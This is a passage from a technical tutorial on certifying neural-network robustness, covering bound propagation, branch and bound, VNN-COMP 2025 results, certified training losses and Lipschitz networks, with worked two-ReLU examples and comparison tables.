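Suppose the example network had a second hidden layer with a unit whose input is h₁ + h₂ − 1. The true range of this input is −1 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 3, and the backward pass gives 2. The backward pass's lower limit depends on α. Wong and Kolter set α to u/(u − l), here ½, which gives −2. Setting α = 0 gives −1, which is exact. Interval arithmetic, which takes the least computation, also gives −1, so its lower limit is tighter than the dual bound with Wong and Kolter's α. Both methods give valid bounds, so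 a verifier can keep the tighter one.

No fixed rule for α is best everywhere. For a margin of 0.3 + ReLU(t) − t/2, with one input t between −1 and 1 and a skip connection that carries t past the ReLU, α = ½ gives the exact minimum of 0.3, while 0 and 1 both give −0.2. CROWN usually picks 0 or 1 by comparing u with the size of l. Its successor α-CROWN treats every α as an adjustable number and raises the bound by gradient ascent. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, write the procedure as a recursion. If φₖ(c) is a proven lower bound on c · h for layer k, then

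$$\varphi_0(c) = c \cdot x - \epsilon \lVert c \rVert_1, \qquad \varphi_k(c) = \max_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \Big[ \varphi_{k-1}\big(W_k^\top g'(\alpha)\big) + b_k \cdot g'(\alpha) + d'(\alpha) \Big]$$

where g′ and d′ are the coefficients and constants from the table, starting from g = c. Any α gives a valid bound, so the ascent can stop at any time. In the two-ReLU example both coefficients are negative and no α appears, so α-CROWN also returns −0.5. So does an exact solution of the linear program, which means that better slopes cannot help here.

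Bounding the margin takes one backward pass per wrong class, but bounding the intermediate layers takes far more computation. In Wong and Kolter's version, the verifier sends one vector through the network for each input value, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 picture, and another for each unstable unit. The total computation grows with the square of the number of hidden units. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduced this to linear growth. Its method estimates the ℓ1 norm without computing every entry, by multiplying by a modest number of vectors of Cauchy-distributed random values and taking the median absolute value of the results. The paper uses this estimate during training, but a certificate still needs the full calculation because an estimate can fall on the wrong side of the true value. The paper also extends the dual to residual networks, whose skip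 connections run in the opposite direction on the backward pass.

These methods are weaker against ℓ2 attackers because they draw a separate interval around each unit's input. The intervals form a box around the ℓ2 ball, and in n dimensions its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or 32 times as far in a layer of 1,024 units. Chiu and colleagues keep track of both the intervals and the shape that the weights give to the ball. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on their sensitivity, they report gains in verified accuracy of 17 to 57.5 per cent over earlier methods.

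When linear relaxation fails to certify a test point, the user can evaluate the network at the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the true margin there is negative, that input is an adversarial example. In the two-ReLU network, the input with the lowest bound has x₁ = 1 and a true margin of 0.5, so this check does not settle whether an adversarial example exists.

### Exact search

Closing the remaining gap means deciding whether the unstable ReLUs are on or off. Mixed-integer programming does this by giving each unstable unit a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

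$$h \geq 0, \quad h \geq a, \quad h \leq u\,\delta, \quad h \leq a - l\,(1 - \delta), \quad \delta \in \{0, 1\}$$

With δ = 1 these conditions force h = a, and with δ = 0 they force h = 0. If δ can also take any value between 0 and 1, the conditions describe exactly the triangle. A solver that first ignores the whole-number requirement therefore starts from the linear relaxation, which gives −0.5 in the example, and then tries values of δ.

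Branch and bound does the same without a general-purpose solver. It splits the ball according to the sign of one ReLU's input, bounds each part, and splits again wherever the bound is still negative. In the example, the part with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 needs no second split. In the part with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 the linear relaxation still gives −0.5, because its worst point, (1, 1), belongs to that part. Splitting it on the sign of x₁ − x₂ finishes the proof:

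| Branch | Margin in this branch | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2x₁ | 0.5 |

The three branches cover the whole ball, so the margin never falls below 0.5. The input (1, 0) attains that value, so the bound is exact.

A branch gives the verifier an extra fact, such as a ≤ 0 for one unit, and ordinary backward passes have no place for it. β-CROWN, from 2021, adds the fact to the bound with a multiplier β. If $\underline{m}(x)$ is the current linear lower bound on the margin, then

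$$\min_{x' \in B,\; a(x') \leq 0} m(x') \;\geq\; \max_{\beta \geq 0}\; \min_{x' \in B} \big[\, \underline{m}(x') + \beta\, a(x') \,\big]$$

This is valid because β a(x′) is never positive inside the branch. For a branch with a ≥ 0, the sign of the β term changes. Suppose the linear bound is 1 − x₁ − x₂ in the branch where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. Its minimum over the full ball is −1, at the point (1, 1), which is outside the branch. Setting β = 1 cancels the terms in x and raises the bound to 1. For a unit in a deeper layer, the pass adds β to the unit's coefficient when it gets there. Each branch takes little more computation than α-CROWN, and a graphics processor can handle many branches together.

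The table compares these results with the semidefinite value, which is 2.5 − (1 + √2) for both programs from the last section.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Certified? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | −1.5 | no |
| Linear relaxation (dual network, CROWN, α-CROWN) | −0.5 | no |
| Semidefinite program | 0.086 | yes |
| Branch and bound or mixed-integer program | 0.5 | yes |

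### Why exact search can run out of time

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that exact verification is NP-hard by building networks that encode 3-SAT, the yes/no puzzle described earlier.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the report on an annual contest between verifiers, includes a test set built in a similar way. Its networks have one hidden layer, with one ReLU per condition and two per yes/no variable. The following formulas produce a network of that size. The condition "p or q or not r" becomes ReLU(r − p − q). With inputs of 0 and 1, this is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. For each variable p, the expression ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1) is zero when p is 0 or 1 and positive in between, which penalises answers that are neither yes nor no. All these terms are non-negative for inputs between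 0 and 1. Their sum can reach zero only if the puzzle has a solution, so finding the minimum shows whether a solution exists.

The contest used 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and three of the tools solved them all. Another tool, nnenum, solved 44.

Branch and bound may need a branch for every combination of unstable ReLUs. At a thousandth of a second per branch, 20 unstable units would take at most about 17 minutes and 30 units at most about 12 days. Good bounds close most branches long before the search reaches every combination, but a larger radius hinders this by making more units unstable and enlarging each triangle.

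A verifier that reaches its time limit returns the lowest bound among the branches still open. In the example, stopping after the first split would leave the overall bound at −0.5 and the point undecided, even though one half of the ball was settled. A complete verifier with a time limit is in practice incomplete, and the share of points it leaves undecided depends on the network, the hardware and the limit.

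### The ranking changes from network to network

The order in the table above is specific to that network. Raghunathan and colleagues note that for a single ReLU, the linear relaxation is tighter than the semidefinite one. Suppose the margin is 0.8 − ReLU(t) + 0.75t, with t between −1 and 3. The top side of the triangle is ¾(t + 1), so the linear relaxation gives 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, which is exact and certifies the point. The semidefinite program that works one input at a time gives −0.075 and fails to certify it. The semidefinite method has the advantage when several units share inputs, because it constrains their outputs jointly. A program can also include both sets of constraints, but it takes more computation.

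The 2025 contest shows similar reversals between complete tools. On the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, nnenum solved every problem and tied for first place. On a set of larger image classifiers, it solved 12.8 per cent of the problems, while the best tool solved 85 per cent. PyRAT came third overall but was the only tool to solve all 100 problems about small camera movements.

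### How far current verifiers reach

Kaulen and colleagues report on seven tools. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits for the problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with β-CROWN's branch and bound and adds further constraints called cutting planes. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks. Where the report states no time limit for single problems, the table gives the highest average limit per problem that the six-hour total allows.

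| Benchmark | Network | Input values | Time limit | Proven safe | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 units in 6 layers | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentences) | 128 hidden ReLUs | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CORA (images) | 7 layers of 250 ReLUs | 784 or 3,072 | average ≤ 120 s | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| MetaRoom (camera movement) | up to 7.4 million weights | 5,376 | average ≤ 216 s | 94 | 5 | 1 |
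| NN4Sys (databases, video) | up to 37 million weights | 1 to 308 | average ≤ 111 s | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | residual networks, 2.5 to 3.8 million weights | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |

The original runs on the ACAS Xu problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Several tools now settle nearly all of these problems in under two minutes each.

The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest NN4Sys networks have about ten times as many weights as the CIFAR-100 ones, but few inputs. The MetaRoom pictures have thousands of values, but the camera moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or a fraction of a thousandth of a degree. In the CIFAR-100 problems, an attacker may alter every pixel value, and 35.5 per cent of these problems remained undecided. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier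 to verify than ordinary networks. But the benchmark's organisers removed every picture that plain CROWN could certify, so the 50 per cent proven safe understates the certified accuracy on a full test set.

Work on transformers is still at an earlier stage. The contest's extended track contained two CIFAR-10 vision transformers with only two or three layers, tested at a radius of 1/255.

A tool called NNV scored highest on CIFAR-100, reporting 190 of 200 problems as safe. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 problems, so at least 19 of NNV's answers must be wrong. These errors may arise because one of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees. Kaulen and colleagues list 19 incorrect results for NNV in a second scoring, which accepted counterexamples within a small rounding tolerance. A tool's share of solved problems is therefore worth checking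 against the counterexamples that other tools have found. The next contest was due to take place in Lisbon in July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*).

### A tighter relaxation for very small networks

Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit of semidefinite programs at about 10,000 neurons, compared with millions for linear bounds. Researchers have nevertheless recently turned to the doubly non-negative relaxation, which is even tighter but needs more computation. It writes each ReLU's input as a positive part minus a negative part, a = h⁺ − h⁻, where at least one of the two is zero. As before, a matrix holds the products of all pairs of variables and must be positive semidefinite. The new condition is that no entry may be negative, because products of non-negative numbers are never negative.

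In the two-ReLU example, the semidefinite optimum assigns a product of about −0.21 to the negative parts of the two units. The new condition rules out this value, so the bound must improve on 0.086. In *(DNN)^2*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) plot the permitted outputs for the same pair of ReLUs and find that the region is strictly smaller than the semidefinite one.

Their tests use random networks, most of them with two inputs and a few hidden units. On networks with ten hidden units, their method matched the exact answer in 95 per cent of cases. A standard solver ran out of memory on a network with 121 hidden units, arranged in 11 layers of 11.

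Zhang and colleagues replace the large matrix with the product of a thin matrix and its transpose, which makes the running time grow much more slowly. However, the problem is then no longer convex, and a solver may stop at a local minimum above the true one, which is not a safe lower bound. The method therefore needs a second calculation to prove that the minimum is global. For now, that calculation is a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the method loses much of the time saved. Whether the relaxation stays nearly exact on larger, trained networks is an open question.

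### Choosing a method

It makes sense to attack the point first, because a successful attack shows that it is not robust, and then to try the methods in order, starting with the one that needs the least computation. The network sizes below are rough, and the radius and how the network was trained can matter more than size.

| Network | Time per input | Method | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any size, trained to have narrow intervals | two predictions | interval bound propagation | try linear relaxation |
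| Up to millions of units | seconds | CROWN, then α-CROWN | search if the bound is close to zero |
| Up to a few million weights, with a small radius or few inputs | one or two minutes on a graphics processor | α,β-CROWN | undecided; more time may help |
| A few thousand ReLUs, of which at most a few hundred are unstable | seconds to minutes | mixed-integer program, with α-CROWN supplying l and u | undecided; keep the best bound reached |
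| Up to about 10,000 units, not trained for verification, too many unstable units to search | tens of minutes | semidefinite program | undecided; linear bounds may still succeed |
| About 100 hidden units or fewer | seconds to minutes | exact search; the doubly non-negative relaxation is still experimental | rare at this size |

The time per input determines which methods are practical for a full test set. One machine would need almost six months to process the 10,000 MNIST test digits at 25 minutes each, and under twelve days at 100 seconds each. A user with less time can run the fast methods on every point and the slow ones only on points that remain undecided.

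## Training a network so that it can be certified

Whether a verifier succeeds depends heavily on how the network was trained. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a software library and benchmark for certified training, used PGD attacks at a radius of 2/255 to train a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The network classified 72.4 per cent of the test images correctly under attack, but a complete verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same design, trained with a different loss, was certified on 64.4 per cent of the images. This second network's accuracy on unaltered images was 78.8 per cent, compared with 88.7 per cent for the attack-trained network and 91.3 per cent after ordinary training.

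### What certified training changes

The two-ReLU network from the last section shows how training can make a certificate possible. Give its second input an adjustable weight c:

$$m(x) = 2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + c\,x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - c\,x_2)$$

Both inputs again range from −1 to 1, and c = 1 gives the earlier network. The worst-case margin is 0.5, at (1, 0), for every c between 0 and 1. The interval bound is 2.5 − 2(1 + c) = 0.5 − 2c, which is −1.5 for the earlier network and positive only if c is below 0.25.

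Adversarial training has no effect on c if the attack finds (1, 0), because x₂ is zero there and the loss does not depend on c. Training on the interval bound reduces c, which makes the network certifiable but no more robust. The network also relies less on x₂, which lowers ordinary accuracy if x₂ carries information about the class.

In real networks, the optimiser also reduces the number of unstable ReLUs, which leaves branch and bound with fewer units to split. In a CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained on interval bounds at 2/255, only about 1 per cent of the units were unstable. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 67.5 per cent, almost 24 points lower than with ordinary training. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, accuracy was only 0.6 points lower.

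### Training on interval bounds

Gowal and colleagues popularised interval training in 2018. It puts the interval bounds into the cross-entropy formula:

$$L_{\mathrm{IBP}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp\big(-\underline{m}_i(x, \epsilon)\big)\Big)$$

Here the underlined m with subscript i is the interval lower bound on the correct class's margin over class i. The result is an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Each training step takes about twice as long as an ordinary one.

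Starting training at the full radius usually fails because the intervals widen from layer to layer. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) reports interval losses of around 10⁵ to 10⁶ for CIFAR-10 networks trained only against attacks. For comparison, a network that gives all ten classes equal probability has an ordinary loss of 2.3.

The usual remedy is to raise the radius gradually from zero. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Melis and colleagues raise it over 120 of the 240 passes through the training images. They lower the learning rate only after training for some time at the full radius. In 2021, Shi and colleagues also introduced a way of choosing the starting weights that keeps the intervals growing at a constant rate from layer to layer.

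### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Linear relaxations certify more points than intervals do on an ordinary network, which is a reason to try training with them. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained one MNIST architecture with several relaxations at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate, conventionally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

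| Relaxation in the training loss | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals only for unstable ReLUs) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) (intervals for hidden layers, then CROWN) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bound) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Intervals gave the best result despite being the loosest bounds. The cause must lie in the optimisation, at least for hBox, which is provably tighter than intervals on every network. If training found the best possible weights for each method, hBox would do at least as well as intervals, because it can certify every point that intervals certify on the best interval-trained network. Jovanović and colleagues prove this for any pair of relaxations in which one is strictly tighter.

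They identify two properties that make a loss hard to minimise. One is discontinuity, which affects CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox. Suppose a network has a single input x between −1 and 1, an adjustable bias b, and the margin

$$m(x) = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b)$$

For b near zero, the worst-case margin is 0.5, and intervals give exactly this value. CROWN's bound is also 0.5 when b is slightly negative, because its lower line for the ReLU has slope 0. When b becomes slightly positive, the slope jumps to 1 and the bound drops to b − 0.5, or about −0.5. A larger b improves the bound on this side of the jump, so gradient descent on the loss increases b and moves away from the better values just below zero.

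The other property is sensitivity, meaning that small changes in the weights alter the loss in a strongly non-linear way. DeepZ has no jumps, but its slope u/(u − l) depends on the weights. In the example, the slope is (1 + b)/2 and the bound is b²/2. In a deep network, the bound multiplies many such slopes, and each depends on all the weights before it. Interval bounds are continuous and much less sensitive.

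*Gaussian loss smoothing* smooths out the jumps by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. In the example, this turns the step at b = 0 into a slope that leads gradient descent towards the lower loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proves that smoothing reduces both problems and tests two versions of it. PGPE doesn't need gradients, so it works even with relaxations that don't have them, while RGS uses gradients and is much faster. Combined with tight relaxations, these versions outperformed the best earlier methods on the same architecture in many settings.

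Careful tuning also weakens the paradox. In the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, a version of CROWN-IBP certified more images than interval training in three of five settings. On CIFAR-10, it certified 57.1 per cent against 56.0 at 2/255, but only 32.6 per cent against 35.3 at 8/255. Mao and colleagues still consider intervals the most effective relaxation for training, and the methods that now certify the most images use intervals.

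### Mixing attacks with intervals

Interval training can sacrifice accuracy to tighten bounds that a complete verifier could tighten by itself. Newer losses therefore give the intervals less influence and use an attack for the rest.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues proposed in 2023, first runs an attack. It then computes interval bounds over a small box around the attacked input instead of over the whole ball. The box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and its centre c(x) is the attacked input, moved inwards if necessary so that the box stays inside the ball:

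$$L_{\mathrm{SABR}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} \exp\big(-\underline{m}_i(c(x), \lambda\epsilon)\big)\Big)$$

MTL-IBP, from a 2024 paper by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, instead takes a weighted sum of the attack loss and the interval loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{MTL}} = (1 - \alpha)\, L_{\mathrm{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

This is adversarial training when α = 0 and interval training when α = 1. A related loss, CC-IBP, applies the same weights to the margins before computing the cross-entropy. TAPS uses intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that the intervals' overestimate and the attack's underestimate partly cancel.

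In the two-ReLU network, if the attack reaches (1, 0), SABR with λ = 0.1 uses a box centred on (0.9, 0). The interval bound over this box is 0.5 − 0.2c instead of 0.5 − 2c, so SABR still favours a smaller c, but far less strongly.

Neither loss is a valid upper bound on the adversarial loss, because the attack may miss the worst input and the rest of the calculation may not make up the difference. In the example with c = 1, a gradient attack that starts at (0, 0) does not move, because software normally sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0. The table shows each loss in this case, where the true adversarial loss is 0.47.

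| Training loss | Attack reaches (1, 0) | Attack stays at (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack loss | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| SABR, λ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.12 |
| Interval loss | 1.70 | 1.70 |

When the attack fails, both mixed losses fall well below the true value, so a low training loss proves nothing about the network.

### Why the certificates are still valid

A certificate applies to a finished network, however it was trained. A sound verifier computes its own bounds over the full ball from the final weights, without using the training loss. A poor training loss can therefore leave the network with few certificates, but it cannot make any of them false.

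Mao and colleagues ran three verifiers on their CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255. The complete verifier was MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound tool.

| Training method | Certified by intervals | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 54.2% | 54.6% | 56.0% |
| SABR | 12.1% | 44.8% | 63.6% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.6% | 23.3% | 64.4% |

Interval bounds certify almost nothing on the MTL-IBP network, even though its training loss included them. Their small weight in the loss was still enough to keep the network verifiable by branch and bound. Between 1.5 and 3.4 per cent of its units were unstable, compared with about 1 per cent after interval training. These networks therefore need a complete verifier, and a user who has only fast bounds will do better with interval training.

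In practice, Melis and colleagues attack each image first and then work up from intervals to α,β-CROWN, with at most 1,000 seconds per image.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Networks trained only against attacks have better ordinary accuracy than certifiable ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two methods from 2026 use a network trained this way as the teacher in knowledge distillation, where a second network, the student, learns to imitate it. The teacher's weights stay fixed, and both networks have the same architecture.

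CC-DIST, which De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, introduced in February, makes the student imitate the teacher's features. These are the values that enter the last layer. If tⱼ is the teacher's j-th feature on the original image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CC-DIST}} = L_{\text{CC-IBP}} + \beta \sum_j \max\big\{ (\underline{h}_j - t_j)^2,\; (\overline{h}_j - t_j)^2 \big\}$$

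The lower and upper values of h are mixtures of the student's feature on the attacked image and the interval bounds on that feature, using the same α as in CC-IBP. The extra term is therefore small only if the student's features stay close to the teacher's across the whole mixed range.

On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, CC-DIST raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 79.8 per cent with CC-IBP alone to 81.6, and certified accuracy from 63.5 to 64.4. At 8/255, accuracy on unaltered images rose by about one point, and the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. De Palma also tested ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, at a radius of 1/255, where accuracy on unaltered images rose from 26.4 to 28.6 per cent and certified accuracy from 13.6 to 14.1.

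AD-CERT, which Melis and colleagues introduced in June, makes the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities instead:

$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_T(x) \,\|\, P_S(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\big) + \alpha\, L_{\mathrm{IBP}}$$

P_T(x) is the teacher's list of probabilities for the original image, and P_S(x_adv) is the student's list for the attacked one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are equal. The first term trains the student to respond to an attacked image as the teacher responds to the original. The interval term does not involve the teacher.

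With distillation, the attack part of the loss is lowest at a finite margin, whereas the ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 and another class 0.1, the best margin for the student over that class is ln 6 ≈ 1.8. Melis and colleagues suggest that having a finite target makes training smoother, though their experiments do not isolate the effect. The teacher's robustness mattered a little in those experiments, where certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 35.8 per cent with a robust teacher and 35.4 per cent with a conventionally trained one.

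### How the methods compare

The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in per cent. All the networks use ReLUs and the same seven-layer design. TinyImageNet is a set of 64 × 64 pixel photographs from 200 classes. Melis and colleagues assembled the comparison, taking most of the earlier results from Mao and colleagues and those for CC-DIST from De Palma.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
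|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or its variant STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |

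At the two small radii, AD-CERT certifies eight to nine points more than interval training and is 12 to 13 points more accurate on unaltered images. At 8/255, eight years of work on the loss have added about five points of accuracy on unaltered images but only about half a point of certified accuracy. SortNet, which has a different architecture, certifies 40.39 per cent at this radius.

The differences among the best methods are small. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points higher than CC-DIST's, while CC-DIST has the higher ordinary accuracy in every column. Random variation between training runs can be as large as these gaps. Over three runs at 8/255, Melis and colleagues report average certified accuracies of 35.78 per cent for AD-CERT and 35.05 for MTL-IBP, with spreads of 0.15 and 0.90. They acknowledge that more tuning might improve CC-DIST's certified accuracy relative to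 AD-CERT's.

The results also come from different verifiers, but this probably explains little of the difference. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, which produced the CC-DIST figures, and the two disagreed on only 15 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. AD-CERT's figures come from α,β-CROWN, which was not part of that comparison.

Tuning has a larger effect. Mao and colleagues reimplemented the older methods, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers), and tuned each method's settings. Almost all the methods improved on their published results. The table shows MTL-IBP's advantage over interval training, in points of certified accuracy, before and after this work.

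| Setting | Lead in published results | Lead after tuning both |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The newer methods keep most of their large leads at small radii, but almost none of their leads at large radii. On MNIST at radius 0.3, interval training had a published certified accuracy of 93.10 per cent. The new code reached 93.18 per cent with the same settings and 93.80 per cent after tuning, which is higher than any published result for the newer methods in the comparison. A new training method therefore needs to be compared with well-tuned older ones, especially when the claimed gain is below one percentage point.

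### Choosing the weight on the interval term

The weight α controls the trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Mao and colleagues for both extremes of α and a good value in between. The networks also differ in some other settings, such as the strength of regularisation.

| Radius | α | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
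|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0 (attacks only) | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | 0.01 | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% |
| 2/255 | 1 (intervals only) | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% |
| 8/255 | 0 (attacks only) | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |
| 8/255 | 1 (intervals only) | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |

If α is too small, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack look good, but certified accuracy is far lower because the verifier runs out of time. If α is too large, ordinary accuracy is low, and at small radii so are certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. The last two are nearly equal in this case, which can be mistaken for success. The remedy is to reduce α until certified accuracy stops rising.

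Melis and colleagues traced this curve for AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, using eight values of α from 0.05 down to 0.0005. Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first but then dropped sharply, so it is safer to start above the best value of α and lower it gradually.

Good starting values are higher for larger radii. For MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues searched values from 0.01 to 0.05 for the small radii and from 0.4 to 0.6 for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT uses 0.01 and 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 0.005 on TinyImageNet. SABR's λ, which sets the radius of its box, also increases, from 0.1 at 2/255 to 0.7 at 8/255.

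Running the complete verifier for every candidate value of α takes too long. For AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about seven hours and certification about three days. Melis and colleagues therefore also looked at the share of unstable ReLUs and the share of images that intervals alone could certify. The interval share can mislead at small radii. It was only 0.6 per cent on the MTL-IBP network that had certificates for 64.4 per cent of the images. A practical compromise is to run the complete verifier for only the most promising values, on a few hundred images held back from the training set. Choosing α on the test set would make the final result look better than it is.

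On a deep network, a weighted sum may have no good value of α. Suppose the attack loss is 1 and the interval loss starts at 10⁶. With α = 0.01, the interval term contributes 10,000 and training becomes unstable. With α = 10⁻⁵, it contributes 10 at first, but only 0.01 once the interval loss has fallen to 1,000. The bounds are still useless at that point, yet reducing the interval loss further would barely lower the total loss.

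A loss called Exp-IBP avoids this by multiplying powers of the two losses:

$$L_{\text{Exp-IBP}} = L_{\mathrm{attack}}^{\,1-\alpha} \cdot L_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}$$

With α = 0.1, the same fall in the interval loss from 10⁶ to 1,000 halves the total, from about 4 to 2, and each further thousandfold reduction halves it again. De Palma and colleagues compared the two losses on an 18-layer residual network at 8/255, using a short training schedule that did not gradually increase the radius. They tuned both losses for certification with interval bounds. Exp-IBP reached almost 20 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, while MTL-IBP stayed near zero.

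## Certifying large networks by limited sensitivity or added noise

Certified training has mostly produced seven-layer networks for images up to 64 × 64 pixels, partly because a verifier must compute bounds for every neuron. Two other approaches avoid that step and work on ImageNet photographs. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change, so the margin at a point directly gives a certified radius. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote, and the certificate depends only on how one-sided the vote is.

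### From a Lipschitz constant to a radius

A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. For a network with the list of class scores F, this means that

$$\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert_2 \;\leq\; L \, \lVert x' - x \rVert_2 \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

The smallest L that satisfies this is the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 and the runner-up 0.5. The shortest way to a tie is to lower the first score by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, which moves the list of scores by √(0.04 + 0.04) ≈ 0.28. The input must therefore move at least that far. In general,

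$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

If ℓ∞ distance replaces ℓ2 distance for both inputs and scores, each of the two scores can change by up to L times the size of the input change, so the divisor is 2L. Computing the certificate requires only the scores from one ordinary prediction.

The Lipschitz constant L is difficult to find. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the standard rule that the constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. In ℓ2 distance, the constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. In the two-ReLU network with margin 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the first layer stretches every vector by √2 and the output weights have length √2, so the margin has a constant of at most 2. The certified radius at the origin is therefore 2.5/2 =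 1.25. The √2 in the formula is unnecessary here because the bound applies to the margin itself. The radius is exact, since the margin is zero at (1.25, 0).

In most networks, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is far higher than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the product is about a million, while the true constant is still 1.

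A large margin is weak evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of Lipschitz networks, plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 picture for two networks. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same picture.

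### Keeping the constant at one

The product rule loses nothing when the weight matrices are orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW is the identity matrix. Then

$$\lVert Wx \rVert_2^2 = x^\top W^\top W x = \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

so each layer preserves every distance, and a stack of such layers does too. With activations whose constant is 1, the whole network is 1-Lipschitz.

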